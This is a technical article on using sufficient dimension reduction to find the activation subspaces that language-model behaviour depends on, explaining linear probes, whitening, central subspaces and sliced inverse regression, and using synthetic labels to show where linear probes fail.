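# Sufficient dimension reduction for finding the activation subspace behind a model's behaviour, and the limits of linear probes

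## Activations, linear probes and the test cases used throughout

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and uses the last list to predict the next word. To find out what a model has computed about a text, researchers often train a small classifier on the intermediate lists. The simplest such classifier, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

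If a linear probe predicts a behaviour well, its direction in activation space carries information about that behaviour, but the probe's accuracy does not show whether other directions matter too. Sufficient dimension reduction is a family of statistical methods, developed around regression problems in the 1990s, for finding the smallest set of directions that keeps all the information about an outcome.

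The difference can be large in practice. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes to separate true from false statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. On plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes in layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. One could not have predicted this failure from the probes' scores on plain statements. Poulis et al. then measured two directions separately.

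One of the two directions separates true from false plain statements, but its order is reversed for negated statements. The other, the general direction, works for both kinds. At layer 7 the first direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and in the middle layers the general direction explained more.

### From activations to a probe

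Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and after each layer it has a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). A 20-token sentence therefore produces 640 vectors. An activation, written X, is one of these vectors. It consists of the d numbers at one layer and one token position, so d is 4,096 for this model. Y is the behaviour to be explained.

Researchers have to choose which layer and token position to read activations from. Poulis and colleagues use the final token because, in these models, only the last position has access to the whole text. The other common choice is to average over the response's tokens. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) compared both methods in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* while looking for a direction that separates correct from faulty programs, and the better choice differed between the two benchmarks.

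Every linear method uses projection. For example, the projection of a two-number activation, (3, 1), onto the diagonal line in the direction (1, 1) is (2, 2), the nearest point on that line. Projection discards the remainder, (1, −1). Projecting an activation of 4,096 numbers onto one direction leaves a single score, and projecting it onto a three-dimensional subspace leaves three.

A linear probe computes such a score and converts it into a probability:

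$$P(Y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The weight vector w is the probe's direction, and b shifts the threshold. Logistic regression fits w and b to labelled activations by minimising the cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Kramár and colleagues classify whole prompts, so they first average the score over all tokens. They trace linear probes to Alain and Bengio (2016). A support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the classes, also produces a linear probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares both methods with a small neural network, which is a nonlinear probe.

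The difference of means needs no optimisation at all. One averages the activations with the label, averages those without it, and subtracts:

$$\delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The resulting vector mixes everything that differs on average between the two groups. In Ribeiro and colleagues' case, that could include the programs' length or formatting as well as their correctness.

### Covariance, whitening and two different directions

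Logistic regression and the difference of means often give different directions because of the covariance between activation coordinates. Take two coordinates, u and v, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is the average of the product uv. It is positive if they tend to rise together and zero if there is no straight-line trend between them. If it is 0.8, a scatterplot shows a narrow ellipse, with variance 1.8 along the diagonal and 0.2 across it. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

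Whitening changes the coordinates so that the ellipse becomes a circle and the new coordinates have variance 1 and covariance 0. In the example, the new coordinates can be 1.49u − 0.75v and 1.49v − 0.75u. Other whitening matrices work equally well, because a round cloud stays round when rotated. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) notes that the matrix used here, $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, is the only symmetric one.

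Now suppose two equally common classes share that covariance and differ in mean only along u, by 1. The difference of means is (1, 0), but the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.8). It uses v, even though v has the same average in both classes, because subtracting some of v cancels noise that u and v share. With Gaussian noise, a classifier using the difference of means as its weights is correct in 69% of cases, and the best linear classifier is correct in 80%.

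Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave the general formula for the corrected direction in *The Geometry of Truth*, an early study of truth probes on the LLaMA-2 models. The direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where Σ is the within-class covariance, and it coincides with Fisher's linear discriminant analysis of 1936. They also proved that logistic regression finds the same direction if both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance. They argued that a good classifier can be a poor guide to where the model represents truth, because its weights partly serve to cancel interference from other features.

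Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and treat the two as different kinds of object. A difference of means is a displacement between points, whereas probe weights define a function that gives each point a score. They are easy to confuse because both are lists of d numbers. If we replace every activation x with Ax, for an invertible matrix A, the difference of means δ becomes Aδ, but the probe weights w become $A^{-\top}w$. In the Gaussian case above, the two point the same way once the data are whitened within each class.

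### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers usually justify looking for directions with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularised it in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

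Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) give an architectural argument for it in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, and the final token scores are a linear function of that sum. Any feature that a linear map reads out must therefore lie in a fixed subspace, whatever the context. The argument is sound, but the theorem assumes that features are linearly readable, so it does not cover a feature that only the non-linear parts of a network can extract.

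They found such a case when they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output step with a small non-linear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some other training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded.

The strong version of the hypothesis, on which every feature has a single direction, looks false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral, which Lee and colleagues list as counterexamples. A circle still fits in a plane, so Yao and colleagues count it as compatible with linearity as long as the claim is about subspaces. This weaker claim is what matters for sufficient dimension reduction, because the method allows Y to depend on its few projections in any way, linear or not.

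The definition of the feature also matters. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study of a network trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at distinguishing black discs from white ones, but 99% at distinguishing "my disc" from "your disc". They conclude that no one can test a claim of linearity unless it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

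### Outside labels and the model's own output

Y can be an external label, such as whether a statement is true or false, or a quantity computed from the model's output. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on true/false labels and used the difference log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) to see what the model would answer.

That second quantity is usually known as the logit difference. A model gives every token a in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, $z_a$, and exponentiates and normalises the scores to get probabilities. The normalising term is the same for all tokens, so it cancels, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) shows in a short derivation:

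$$\log P(a) - \log P(b) = z_a - z_b$$

The measure has practical advantages. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that it is unaffected by anything that raises both answers equally and that it detects partial shifts too small to change the top answer. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements, the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 on 59% of the examples, so even large changes in the logits had a negligible effect on the probability there.

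Leaving aside the normalisation step before the output, the logit difference between two tokens is a dot product of the last-layer activation with one fixed direction, so that direction is enough to determine it. *For What Reason?* (2026) starts from this fact in its study of the choice between "able" and "unable". *Rule vs.Consequence* instead pools four tokens for acceptance and four for rejection, and that score can depend on the last activation through as many as seven directions. At earlier layers, the number of directions has to be determined empirically, because non-linear layers lie between the activation and the output, and attention brings in information from other token positions.

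A probe may be able to read an outside label from activations even if the model doesn't use that label. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and a probe gives evidence only about whether the representation has formed.

### When the rest adds nothing

Conditional independence gives a precise meaning to "no other direction matters". Suppose u and v from the earlier example, with covariance 0.8, are jointly Gaussian, and let Y be the sign of u. The sign of v agrees with Y about 80% of the time, so v alone predicts Y fairly well. But once u is known, v adds no information about Y. In other words, Y is independent of v given u, written $Y \perp v \mid u$.

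Zero covariance is weaker than independence. If u is a standard Gaussian and v = u² − 1, their covariance is 0, even though u determines v.

Sufficient dimension reduction requires conditional independence with the whole activation in place of v and a few projections of it in place of u. In the notation of *Unified Distributed Estimation Framework for Sufficient Dimension Reduction Based on Conditional Moments* (2025), this is $Y \perp X \mid \beta^\top X$, where the columns of β are the directions to keep.

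### Four labels with known answers

It is hard to tell whether a method has missed part of the correct subspace in a real model, because nobody knows what that subspace is. We therefore use artificial data, for which the subspace is known. Let X be a standard Gaussian vector with d = 4096 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its covariance matrix is the identity, so whitening is unnecessary. We define four labels on X.

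| Label | Definition | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | the sign of $x_1$ | 1 |
| B | whether $x_2^2$ exceeds its median, 0.455 | 1 |
| C | the sign of $x_3 x_4$ | 2 |
| D | the sign of $x_5 x_6 x_7$ | 3 |

Each label splits the data in half, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A linear probe is well suited to label A but fails on the other three.

Label B is positive when $|x_2| > 0.674$. The $x_2$ direction alone determines the label, but the two classes have the same mean along it.

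Predicting label C requires both $x_3$ and $x_4$, because its two values are equally likely given either coordinate alone. No single weighted sum of the two coordinates is enough either. For example, the points (1, 1) and (3, −1) both sum to 2 but have opposite labels, and every other weighted sum also gives the same value to some points with opposite labels. Label D extends this pattern to three coordinates, and its two values are equally likely given any two of them.

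Some natural labels have the same form as label C. For example, a statement that places a city in a country is true if the two belong together and the statement has no "not", or if they do not belong together and it has one. Marks and Tegmark suggested that early layers represent something like this "close association" before they represent truth. If a layer represented only association and negation, each along its own direction, truth would be a label of type C. The colour of an Othello disc is another example, since it depends on whose disc it is and which colour the player to move has. Putting "It is false that ..." before the statement about the city adds a third sign and gives label D.

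The relevant directions lie on the coordinate axes only for convenience. A standard Gaussian has the same distribution after any rotation, so a rotation could spread $x_1$ to $x_7$ over all 4,096 coordinates without changing the number of directions that any label depends on. Treating a model's activations as Gaussian is a real simplification, because whitening can give them the same mean and covariance as this X but cannot make them Gaussian.

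## What the minimal sufficient subspace is and when it exists

A subspace of activation space is sufficient for Y if $Y \perp X \mid \beta^\top X$, where the columns of β span the subspace. Equivalently, Y has the same distribution given the projection $\beta^\top X$ as given the whole activation X. The choice of basis doesn't matter. For example, $x_3$ and $x_4$ determine $x_3 + x_4$ and $x_3 - x_4$, and vice versa, so both pairs contain the same information.

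The whole activation space is always sufficient, and a sufficient subspace stays sufficient when we add directions to it. For label A, the sign of $x_1$, the line along $x_1$ is sufficient, and so is every subspace containing it. *Dimension Reduction for Conditional Mean in Regression* (Cook and Li, 2002) takes the intersection of all sufficient subspaces to single out the smallest. If this intersection is itself sufficient, it is called the central subspace, written $\mathcal{S}_{Y|X}$, and its dimension is the structural dimension. Labels A, B, C and D have structural dimensions 1, 1, 2 and 3.

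When the central subspace exists, it is the only sufficient subspace of minimum dimension, so "the directions that matter" has a definite meaning. The subspace does not determine how Y depends on those directions. For example, label B, which depends on the size of $x_2$, has the same central subspace as a label equal to $x_2$.

### The mean of Y and its whole distribution

Sometimes only the average of Y matters. For this case, Cook and Li consider subspaces for which E(Y | X), the expected value of Y given the activation, is a function of the projection. The intersection of all these subspaces is called the central mean subspace if it also has this property. It lies inside the central subspace, because a projection that determines the whole distribution of Y also determines its mean.

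The central subspace and the central mean subspace can differ. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery II* (2018) repeats an example from R. Dennis Cook's 1998 textbook in which Y is normal with mean zero and only its variance depends on X. If the standard deviation is $e^{x_1}$, the central subspace is the line along $x_1$, but the central mean subspace contains only the zero vector because the mean of Y doesn't depend on X.

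For a two-valued Y, coded as 0 and 1, they coincide. The mean is then a probability:

$$E(Y \mid X) = P(Y = 1 \mid X)$$

For a yes/no label Y, coded as 1 or 0, the mean given X is the probability of a yes. This probability determines the whole distribution of Y, so any projection of X that keeps this mean also keeps everything X tells us about Y. A method that models only the mean can therefore in principle find every relevant direction. Cook and Li give the general condition, that Y depends on X only through the mean of Y given X. A Y without noise also meets this condition, as in the computer simulations that *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (Glaws, Constantine and Cook, 2017) treats as ridge functions.

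The central mean subspace depends on E(Y | X), the mean of Y given X. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding*, a tutorial by Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021), mistakenly defines it as the span of E(X | Y), the mean of X given Y. For label B, both classes have mean activation zero, so that span contains only the zero vector, whereas the central mean subspace is the line along $x_2$.

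### Changing the outcome or the coordinates

Researchers often turn a numerical score into a yes/no label, for example by recording whether a logit difference is positive. This can lose directions but can't add any. If the rest of X says nothing more about Y once the projection is known, it says nothing more about a function h(Y) either. Every subspace that is sufficient for Y is therefore sufficient for h(Y), and

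$$\mathcal{S}_{h(Y)|X} \subseteq \mathcal{S}_{Y|X}$$

The two are equal if h is one-to-one, since one can then recover Y from h(Y).

Suppose a score is $Y = x_1 e^{x_8}$, so that $x_1$ sets its sign and $x_8$ scales its size. The score depends on both directions, but its sign depends only on $x_1$, so someone who studied only the sign would conclude that $x_8$ was irrelevant. Whether the score exceeds 1 depends on both. In Cook's normal example, $Y$ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the activation, so its sign recovers no direction, while any threshold other than zero recovers the $x_1$ direction.

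Using several thresholds protects against such losses. Fertl and Bura (2021), in *Ensemble Conditional Variance Estimator for Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, consider the yes/no variables "Y is at most t" for all thresholds t. The central mean subspaces of these variables together span the central subspace of Y. A finite number of thresholds is enough, but the proof does not show which ones.

Changing the coordinates of X is less risky. If z = Bx + b for an invertible matrix B, then

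$$\beta^\top x = (B^{-\top}\beta)^\top z + \text{constant}$$

so a sufficient direction β for x becomes $B^{-\top}\beta$ for z. The structural dimension stays the same. Yao and colleagues' rule for probe weights has the same form, so the central subspace consists of weights for reading activations and not of displacements between them.

For whitening, B is $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, and the directions are multiplied by $\Sigma^{1/2}$. If the two coordinates u and v again have covariance 0.8 and Y is the sign of u, the sufficient direction is (1, 0) in the original coordinates and (0.894, 0.447) in the whitened ones. Both give the same score, u. Analysts can therefore estimate the central subspace from whitened activations and convert it back by multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. However, whitening changes angles, so the directions perpendicular to the central subspace depend on the coordinates.

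### When the intersection is sufficient

An intersection of sufficient subspaces is always a subspace, but it can be too small to be sufficient. According to Cook's 1998 textbook, if X has a density that is positive on a convex set (one that contains the line segment between any two of its points) and zero elsewhere, then the intersection of any two sufficient subspaces is sufficient, and the central subspace exists. A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so all four test labels have central subspaces.

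A two-dimensional example shows why convexity helps. Let X fill a square, and suppose that $x_1$ alone is sufficient for a yes/no label Y and so is $x_2$ alone. The probability of "yes" can't change along a horizontal step, which keeps $x_2$ fixed, or along a vertical step, which keeps $x_1$ fixed. One step of each kind connects any two points in the square, so the probability is the same everywhere. Y is therefore independent of X, and the zero subspace, which is the intersection of the two axes, is sufficient.

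The argument needs only the steps, and Yin, Li and Cook (2008), in *Successive direction extraction for estimating the central subspace in a multiple-index regression*, extended the theorem to M-sets, where M stands for "matching". Park, Park and Ahn (2025), in *Geometry-preserving and interpretable dimension reduction of compositional data*, describe an M-set as a set of pairs (u, v) in which a "stairway" connects any two pairs, with u or v fixed at each step. Here u and v are an activation's projections onto two sufficient subspaces, and each step must also keep the activation's projection onto their intersection fixed. Any open connected set of pairs qualifies, because one can replace a curved path with many small steps. Some disconnected sets also qualify.

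Real activations may fall into clusters with empty space between them, and then the condition can fail. Suppose the data fill two unit squares, with $x_1$ between 0 and 1 in the left one and between 2 and 3 in the right one, and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 in both. Let Y be the square that a point belongs to. Then $x_1$ determines Y, and so does $2x_1 + x_2$, which is at most 3 on the left and at least 4 on the right. The lines spanned by these two directions intersect only at zero, and projecting onto zero keeps no information about Y, so no central subspace exists.

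The same happens in any number of dimensions whenever a probe separates a bounded set of activations with a margin, because a slightly tilted direction still classifies every activation correctly. The probe's direction is then one of infinitely many sufficient directions, and the definition gives no reason to prefer it. The two truth directions of Poulis and colleagues are a milder case, since distinguishing them requires negated statements.

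Glaws and colleagues point out that convex support is hard to verify from data. Most of the literature assumes that the central subspace exists. *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) also assumes this, but notes that a sufficient subspace always exists, even when a central one doesn't.

### Activations of fixed length

Normalisation makes the set of possible activations non-convex, even without clusters. Suppose that X has two coordinates with $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, so that every activation lies on a circle, and let $Y = x_1^2$. Then $x_1$ determines Y, and so does $x_2$, because $Y = 1 - x_2^2$. Each axis is therefore sufficient, but the two intersect only at zero, and the zero subspace is not sufficient because Y is not constant. There is therefore no central subspace, and the two axes are the only sufficient subspaces of dimension 1, the smallest possible.

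Llama models rescale activations in this way before each attention and feed-forward block. With 4,096 coordinates, the rescaled vector has length 64 before the model applies its learned weights. If $Y = x_1^2$ on this sphere, the line along $x_1$ is sufficient. The 4,095-dimensional subspace of all the other coordinates is also sufficient, because the fixed length means they determine $x_1^2$. Formally, the central subspace still doesn't exist. In practice this matters less than on the circle, because only one of the two subspaces is small and no other single direction is sufficient. Activations read before the rescaling vary in length, so they avoid this particular problem.

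A linear constraint causes a more serious problem, because it makes the intersection of all sufficient subspaces zero for every Y, however simple. GPT-2 and many other models also subtract the mean of the coordinates during normalisation, so the coordinates sum to zero before the learned weights and shifts are applied. Each coordinate is then minus the sum of the others, so dropping any one of them loses no information. A direction that belongs to all sufficient subspaces would therefore have to be zero in every entry. Park and colleagues prove the corresponding result for data that sum to 1, such as the shares of different bacteria in a gut sample.

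They fix this by admitting only subspaces that contain the vector of all ones. The intersection is then sufficient again if the data have a density on a convex region where the constraint holds. For activations, it is simpler to delete one coordinate or work only within the subspace they occupy.

Controlling for another variable can have a similar effect. In an example from *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects* (2026), $Y = x_1 + Z + \text{noise}$, where $Z = x_2$. Given $Z$, both $x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ are sufficient, because subtracting $Z$ from $x_1 + x_2$ recovers $x_1$. The two directions share only the zero vector, so there is no unique smallest subspace given $Z$. A researcher who controls for prompt length would face the same ambiguity if the activations encoded that length exactly.

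### Finitely many activations

A more basic difficulty arises because any dataset is finite. Suppose we have 10,000 distinct activations and choose a direction w at random. Two activations $x_i$ and $x_j$ receive the same score only if

$$w^\top(x_i - x_j) = 0$$

For each pair of activations, the directions that give both the same score form a hyperplane. The roughly 50 million hyperplanes together have zero volume in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction avoids them all with probability 1. Each activation then has a unique score, which determines its label, so the random direction is sufficient for any label, even one assigned by coin toss. A second random direction is also sufficient, and the lines spanned by the two directions intersect only at zero.

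Collecting more data does not remove the problem. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context length, so it can produce only finitely many activations. With Llama-3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ possible 20-token prompts, and in exact arithmetic almost every direction would still give each of their distinct activations a different score. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) mentions a version of Cook's theorem for discrete variables with connected support. It doesn't help here, because each step of a stairway needs two activations with the same score, and no two share a score along a typical direction.

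Such a sufficient direction is useless. If we sorted 10,000 activations by their scores along a random direction, label C would switch between its two values about 5,000 times, and a predictor would have to memorise every switch. The predictor would do no better than guessing on new activations. Computers also store scores with limited precision, and a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, far too few to identify every prompt.

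Asking which directions matter is therefore meaningful only if we assume some smoothness or noise. Fertl and Bura assume smoothness. They require X to have a density and the expected values they estimate to be twice differentiable functions of X, which rules out predictors that memorise.

The alternative is to add a little Gaussian noise to every activation. The noisy activations have a density that is positive everywhere, so Cook's theorem applies and a central subspace exists. It may be large: for 1,000 activations in general position, each with a fixed label, it generally has 999 dimensions, because all the differences between activations help identify which one the noise was added to. In the artificial data, the central subspace for label A is still just the $x_1$ direction, because the coordinates are independent. If the coordinates are correlated, other directions can become relevant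 because they help estimate the original $x_1$ from its noisy value. Any claim that a subspace is sufficient for a real model therefore depends on the chosen noise level or class of smooth functions, as do tests of sufficiency.

### Curved features

Even when the central subspace exists, it need not be the shortest description of what the model represents. A single number, the angle, specifies a position on a circle, but recovering the angle takes both coordinates. The horizontal coordinate alone can't distinguish a point in the upper half from its mirror image in the lower half, so the structural dimension is 2 even though the feature has one degree of freedom.

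Days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle, show how noise can increase the number of dimensions needed. If seven points are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, almost any single direction gives them seven different scores, so without noise one dimension is enough to tell them apart. But even along the best direction, the closest two scores are only 0.19 apart, while neighbouring days are 0.87 apart in the plane. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each coordinate, a classifier that uses only the score along that direction mistakes the highest- or lowest-scoring day for its neighbour about one time in six, while one that uses both coordinates almost never errs.

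*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) studies such shapes in general. A representation manifold is the set of points at which a network represents the possible values of a concept. It is a curve for a quantity such as time, a loop for a circular concept, and a sheet for positions on a map. Each of these can bend through more dimensions than the concept has. Modell's probe searches for functions of the concept that a linear function of the activation predicts well, then estimates the direction in which the activation moves as each function changes.

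Modell applied it to Llama 2-7b, an open model from 2023, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. The release year is one number, but the analysis used five functions of it, which together roughly separate the decades. For location, which is two numbers, it used 32 functions, many of them concentrated on single states. The curve of years affects the model's answers about release dates, which moved towards the chosen year when Modell changed the activations by adding vectors that trace the curve.

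If the rest of the activation adds independent Gaussian noise to the curve, the structural dimension for the year (the dimension of its central subspace) equals the dimension of the smallest subspace containing the curve. The two subspaces can differ, just as $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ and δ can point in different directions.

Nonlinear summaries can be shorter than linear ones. For any yes/no label Y, the single number P(Y = 1 | X) is sufficient, whether it depends on one direction of X or on all 4,096. Labels A and D would therefore look equally simple if we allowed nonlinear summaries, and we can tell them apart only by restricting summaries to linear projections.

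## What a linear probe estimates and what it cannot

Training a linear probe chooses the weights that minimise an average loss. Logistic regression assumes that Y depends on one weighted sum of the activation through a particular S-shaped curve, and least squares assumes a straight line. Usually neither assumption is true, but Li and Duan proved in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989) that the probe's direction can still be right.

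Suppose Y depends on X only through one weighted sum, $\beta^\top X$, and the true curve can have any shape. With enough data, the fitted weights are still proportional to β if three conditions hold. The loss must be convex (bowl-shaped) in the score, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The expected loss must have a minimum. X must also satisfy the linearity condition, meaning that among activations with the same value of $\beta^\top X$, the average of any other weighted sum of X is a linear function of that value.

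The same proof works for several directions. If the columns of β span the central subspace, the weights of the best linear predictor lie in that subspace.

To see why, take any weights w and replace each score $w^\top x$ with its average over all activations that share the projection $\beta^\top x$. Y is independent of X given the projection, so the averaging removes only variation that says nothing about Y. For a convex loss, the loss at an average score is never more than the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality), so the averaged score does at least as well as the original. If X has mean zero, the linearity condition gives

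$$E(w^\top X \mid \beta^\top X) = \tilde w^\top X, \qquad \tilde w = \beta(\beta^\top \Sigma \beta)^{-1}\beta^\top \Sigma w$$

The averaged score is therefore also a linear probe, with weights in the central subspace. If there is only one best probe, its weights must be in the central subspace too.

For example, let u and v again be Gaussian with covariance 0.8, and let Y be the sign of u plus noise. The average of v given u is 0.8u, so the probe u + v can do no better than the probe 1.8u. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Networked Information Aggregation* (2026) uses the same argument to extend a result about squared error to other convex losses.

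The theorem doesn't guarantee that the probe's direction spans the central subspace, and a single direction can't span it if the structural dimension is 2 or more. The theorem also allows the weights to be zero, since the zero vector lies in every subspace.

The second condition fails for label A, the sign of $x_1$. The coordinate $x_1$ separates the two classes perfectly, so larger weights always lower the cross-entropy and no minimum exists. In practice, researchers penalise large weights or stop training early. *Classification as Direction Recovery* (2022) shows that a probe trained with a cap on the length of its weight vector still finds exactly the right direction if X has the same distribution after every rotation, as it does in our test data, and a few further conditions hold.

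### When the linearity condition fails

The linearity condition holds for every β if X is Gaussian or, more generally, has a density that is constant on ellipsoids. Portier and Delyon (2011), in *Test Function*, point out that nobody can check the condition directly, because it concerns the projection onto the unknown central subspace. They also show that a weaker property than full symmetry is enough, namely that the distribution of the whitened activations stays the same when the part outside the central subspace changes sign.

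There is a specific reason to doubt the condition for neural networks: their layers compute non-linear functions of earlier features and store the results alongside those features. Take label C, the sign of $x_3x_4$, and suppose the activation has an additional coordinate

$$t = x_3 x_4 + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. Once $x_3$ and $x_4$ are known, t says nothing more about the label, so the central subspace is still the plane of $x_3$ and $x_4$. However, the class means now differ along t, where they are plus and minus 0.637, and along no other coordinate. A linear probe therefore puts all its weight on t. It reaches about 91% accuracy with a direction perpendicular to the central subspace.

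The theorem doesn't apply here because the mean of t given $x_3$ and $x_4$ is their product, which is not linear in them. A model that computes truth from association and negation and retains all three would produce this pattern.

Smaller violations also matter. Glaws and colleagues found that when inputs are spread uniformly over a box, sliced inverse regression, the method described next, can return directions that the outcome doesn't depend on. *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) studies how large the error in least squares can be when the true relation isn't a straight line.

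### Sliced inverse regression

A probe predicts Y from X. Sliced inverse regression (SIR), which Ker-Chau Li introduced in 1991, works in the opposite direction and tracks how the average activation changes with Y. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Whiten the activations, replacing each x with $z = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the sample mean and $\hat\Sigma$ the sample covariance.
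2. Sort the data by Y and cut them into H slices. If Y is a category, each category is a slice.
3. Compute the mean $m_h$ of the whitened activations in each slice, and the share $p_h$ of the data that the slice contains.
4. Form the matrix $M = \sum_h p_h\, m_h m_h^\top$.
5. Take the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, and multiply them by $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$ to get weights for the original activations.

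Each eigenvalue is the fraction of the variance along its direction that lies between slices. For label A the largest eigenvalue is 0.637 and the others are zero, apart from sampling error.

SIR works for the same reason as Li and Duan's theorem. Portier and Delyon give a short proof of a more general fact: if the linearity condition holds, then $E[Z\psi(Y)]$ lies in the central subspace of the whitened activation Z for every function ψ for which this average exists. Given the projection PZ of Z onto the central subspace, Z and Y are independent, so

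$$E[Z\psi(Y)] = E\big[E(Z \mid PZ)\,\psi(Y)\big]$$

and by the linearity condition $E(Z \mid PZ)$ always lies in the subspace. The slice means correspond to functions ψ that equal 1 inside a slice and 0 outside it.

H slices yield at most H − 1 directions. The whitened activations have mean zero, so the slice means, weighted by the share of samples in each slice, add up to zero. The last slice mean is therefore a linear combination of the others and adds no new direction.

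For a two-valued label, SIR gives only one direction, which a linear probe would also find. The difference between the two whitened means is $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the overall covariance and $\delta$ is the ordinary difference of means. Converting it back to the original coordinates gives $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which is the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant analysis. Fisher's formula uses the covariance within classes instead of $\Sigma$, but the two matrices differ only by a multiple of $\delta\delta^\top$, which changes the length of the result but not its direction.

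Tan, Wang and colleagues (2018) note in *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* that SIR gives the maximum likelihood estimate of the central subspace when Y is a category and X is normal within each category. If Y has two classes and they also have the same covariance, the log-odds of a yes are $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ plus a constant, so one direction carries all the information about Y.

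A numerical Y can be divided into more slices. If we slice the earlier score $Y = x_1e^{x_8}$ by sign, SIR finds only the $x_1$ direction. With four slices, the average of $x_8$ is positive in the two outer slices, where the score is strongly positive or strongly negative, and negative in the two inner ones, so SIR finds both directions.

### Differences of means and ridge penalties

The difference of means can point outside the central subspace if it is not multiplied by $\Sigma^{-1}$. Tan and colleagues explain that the mean of a centred $X$ given $Y$ lies in the span of $\Sigma\beta$, which equals the central subspace only if multiplying by $\Sigma$ leaves that subspace unchanged.

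In the example where u and v have covariance 0.8 and Y is the sign of u, the sufficient direction is (1, 0), but the difference of means is (1.60, 1.28), about 39 degrees away. A probe that uses the difference of means as its weights classifies 91% of activations correctly, compared with 100% for (1, 0).

Ridge penalties cause a milder version of this error. A ridge penalty adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the loss, which reduces overfitting. For least squares, the weights become proportional to

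$$(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

With λ = 0, this is the discriminant direction. As λ grows, it turns towards the difference of means. In the example, the weights are proportional to (1, 0.17) for λ = 0.1 and to (1, 0.59) for λ = 1, and their direction approaches that of (1, 0.8) for very large λ.

*Classification as Direction Recovery* bounds the angle θ between the least-squares direction, under a constraint on the weights, and the best linear predictor:

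$$\sin\theta \le \inf_{a \ge 0} \lVert a\Sigma - I \rVert$$

The right-hand side measures how far Σ is from a multiple of the identity. It equals (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest. In the example κ is 9, so the bound is 0.8 and allows an error of up to 53 degrees. When κ is 1,000, the bound guarantees almost nothing, because it allows an error of up to 86 degrees.

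All these directions are the same if Σ is a multiple of the identity. Whitening the activations before applying a penalty therefore avoids the problem, provided there is enough data to estimate the covariance well.

### The four test labels

For label A, the mean of $x_1$ is 0.798 in the positive class and −0.798 in the negative class, and every other coordinate has mean zero in both. Logistic regression, the difference of means and SIR all return the $x_1$ direction.

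For the other three labels, the class means don't differ. Label B depends on $x_2^2$, so it stays the same when $x_2$ changes sign, and the average of $x_2$ must be zero in each class. The same argument applies to label C, which stays the same when $x_3$ and $x_4$ both change sign, and to label D, the sign of $x_5x_6x_7$, which stays the same when any two of the three coordinates change sign.

| Label | Class means | Directions SIR finds | Directions needed |
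|---|---|---|---|
| A | ±0.798 along $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| B | both zero | 0 | 1 |
| C | both zero | 0 | 2 |
| D | both zero | 0 | 3 |

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant predictor under any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. Labels B, C and D meet this condition, so the best logistic probe for each has zero weights and gives every activation a probability of one half. A probe fitted to a finite sample has small random weights instead and performs at chance on new data.

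This result concerns probes trained with a convex loss. Some linear rules do better. For example, the rule $x_2 > 0.674$ classifies label B with 75% accuracy, because it catches half of the positives and misclassifies no negatives. Logistic regression doesn't find this rule, because any weight on $x_2$ raises the predicted probability for the positives on one side, lowers it for those on the other, and increases the cross-entropy overall.

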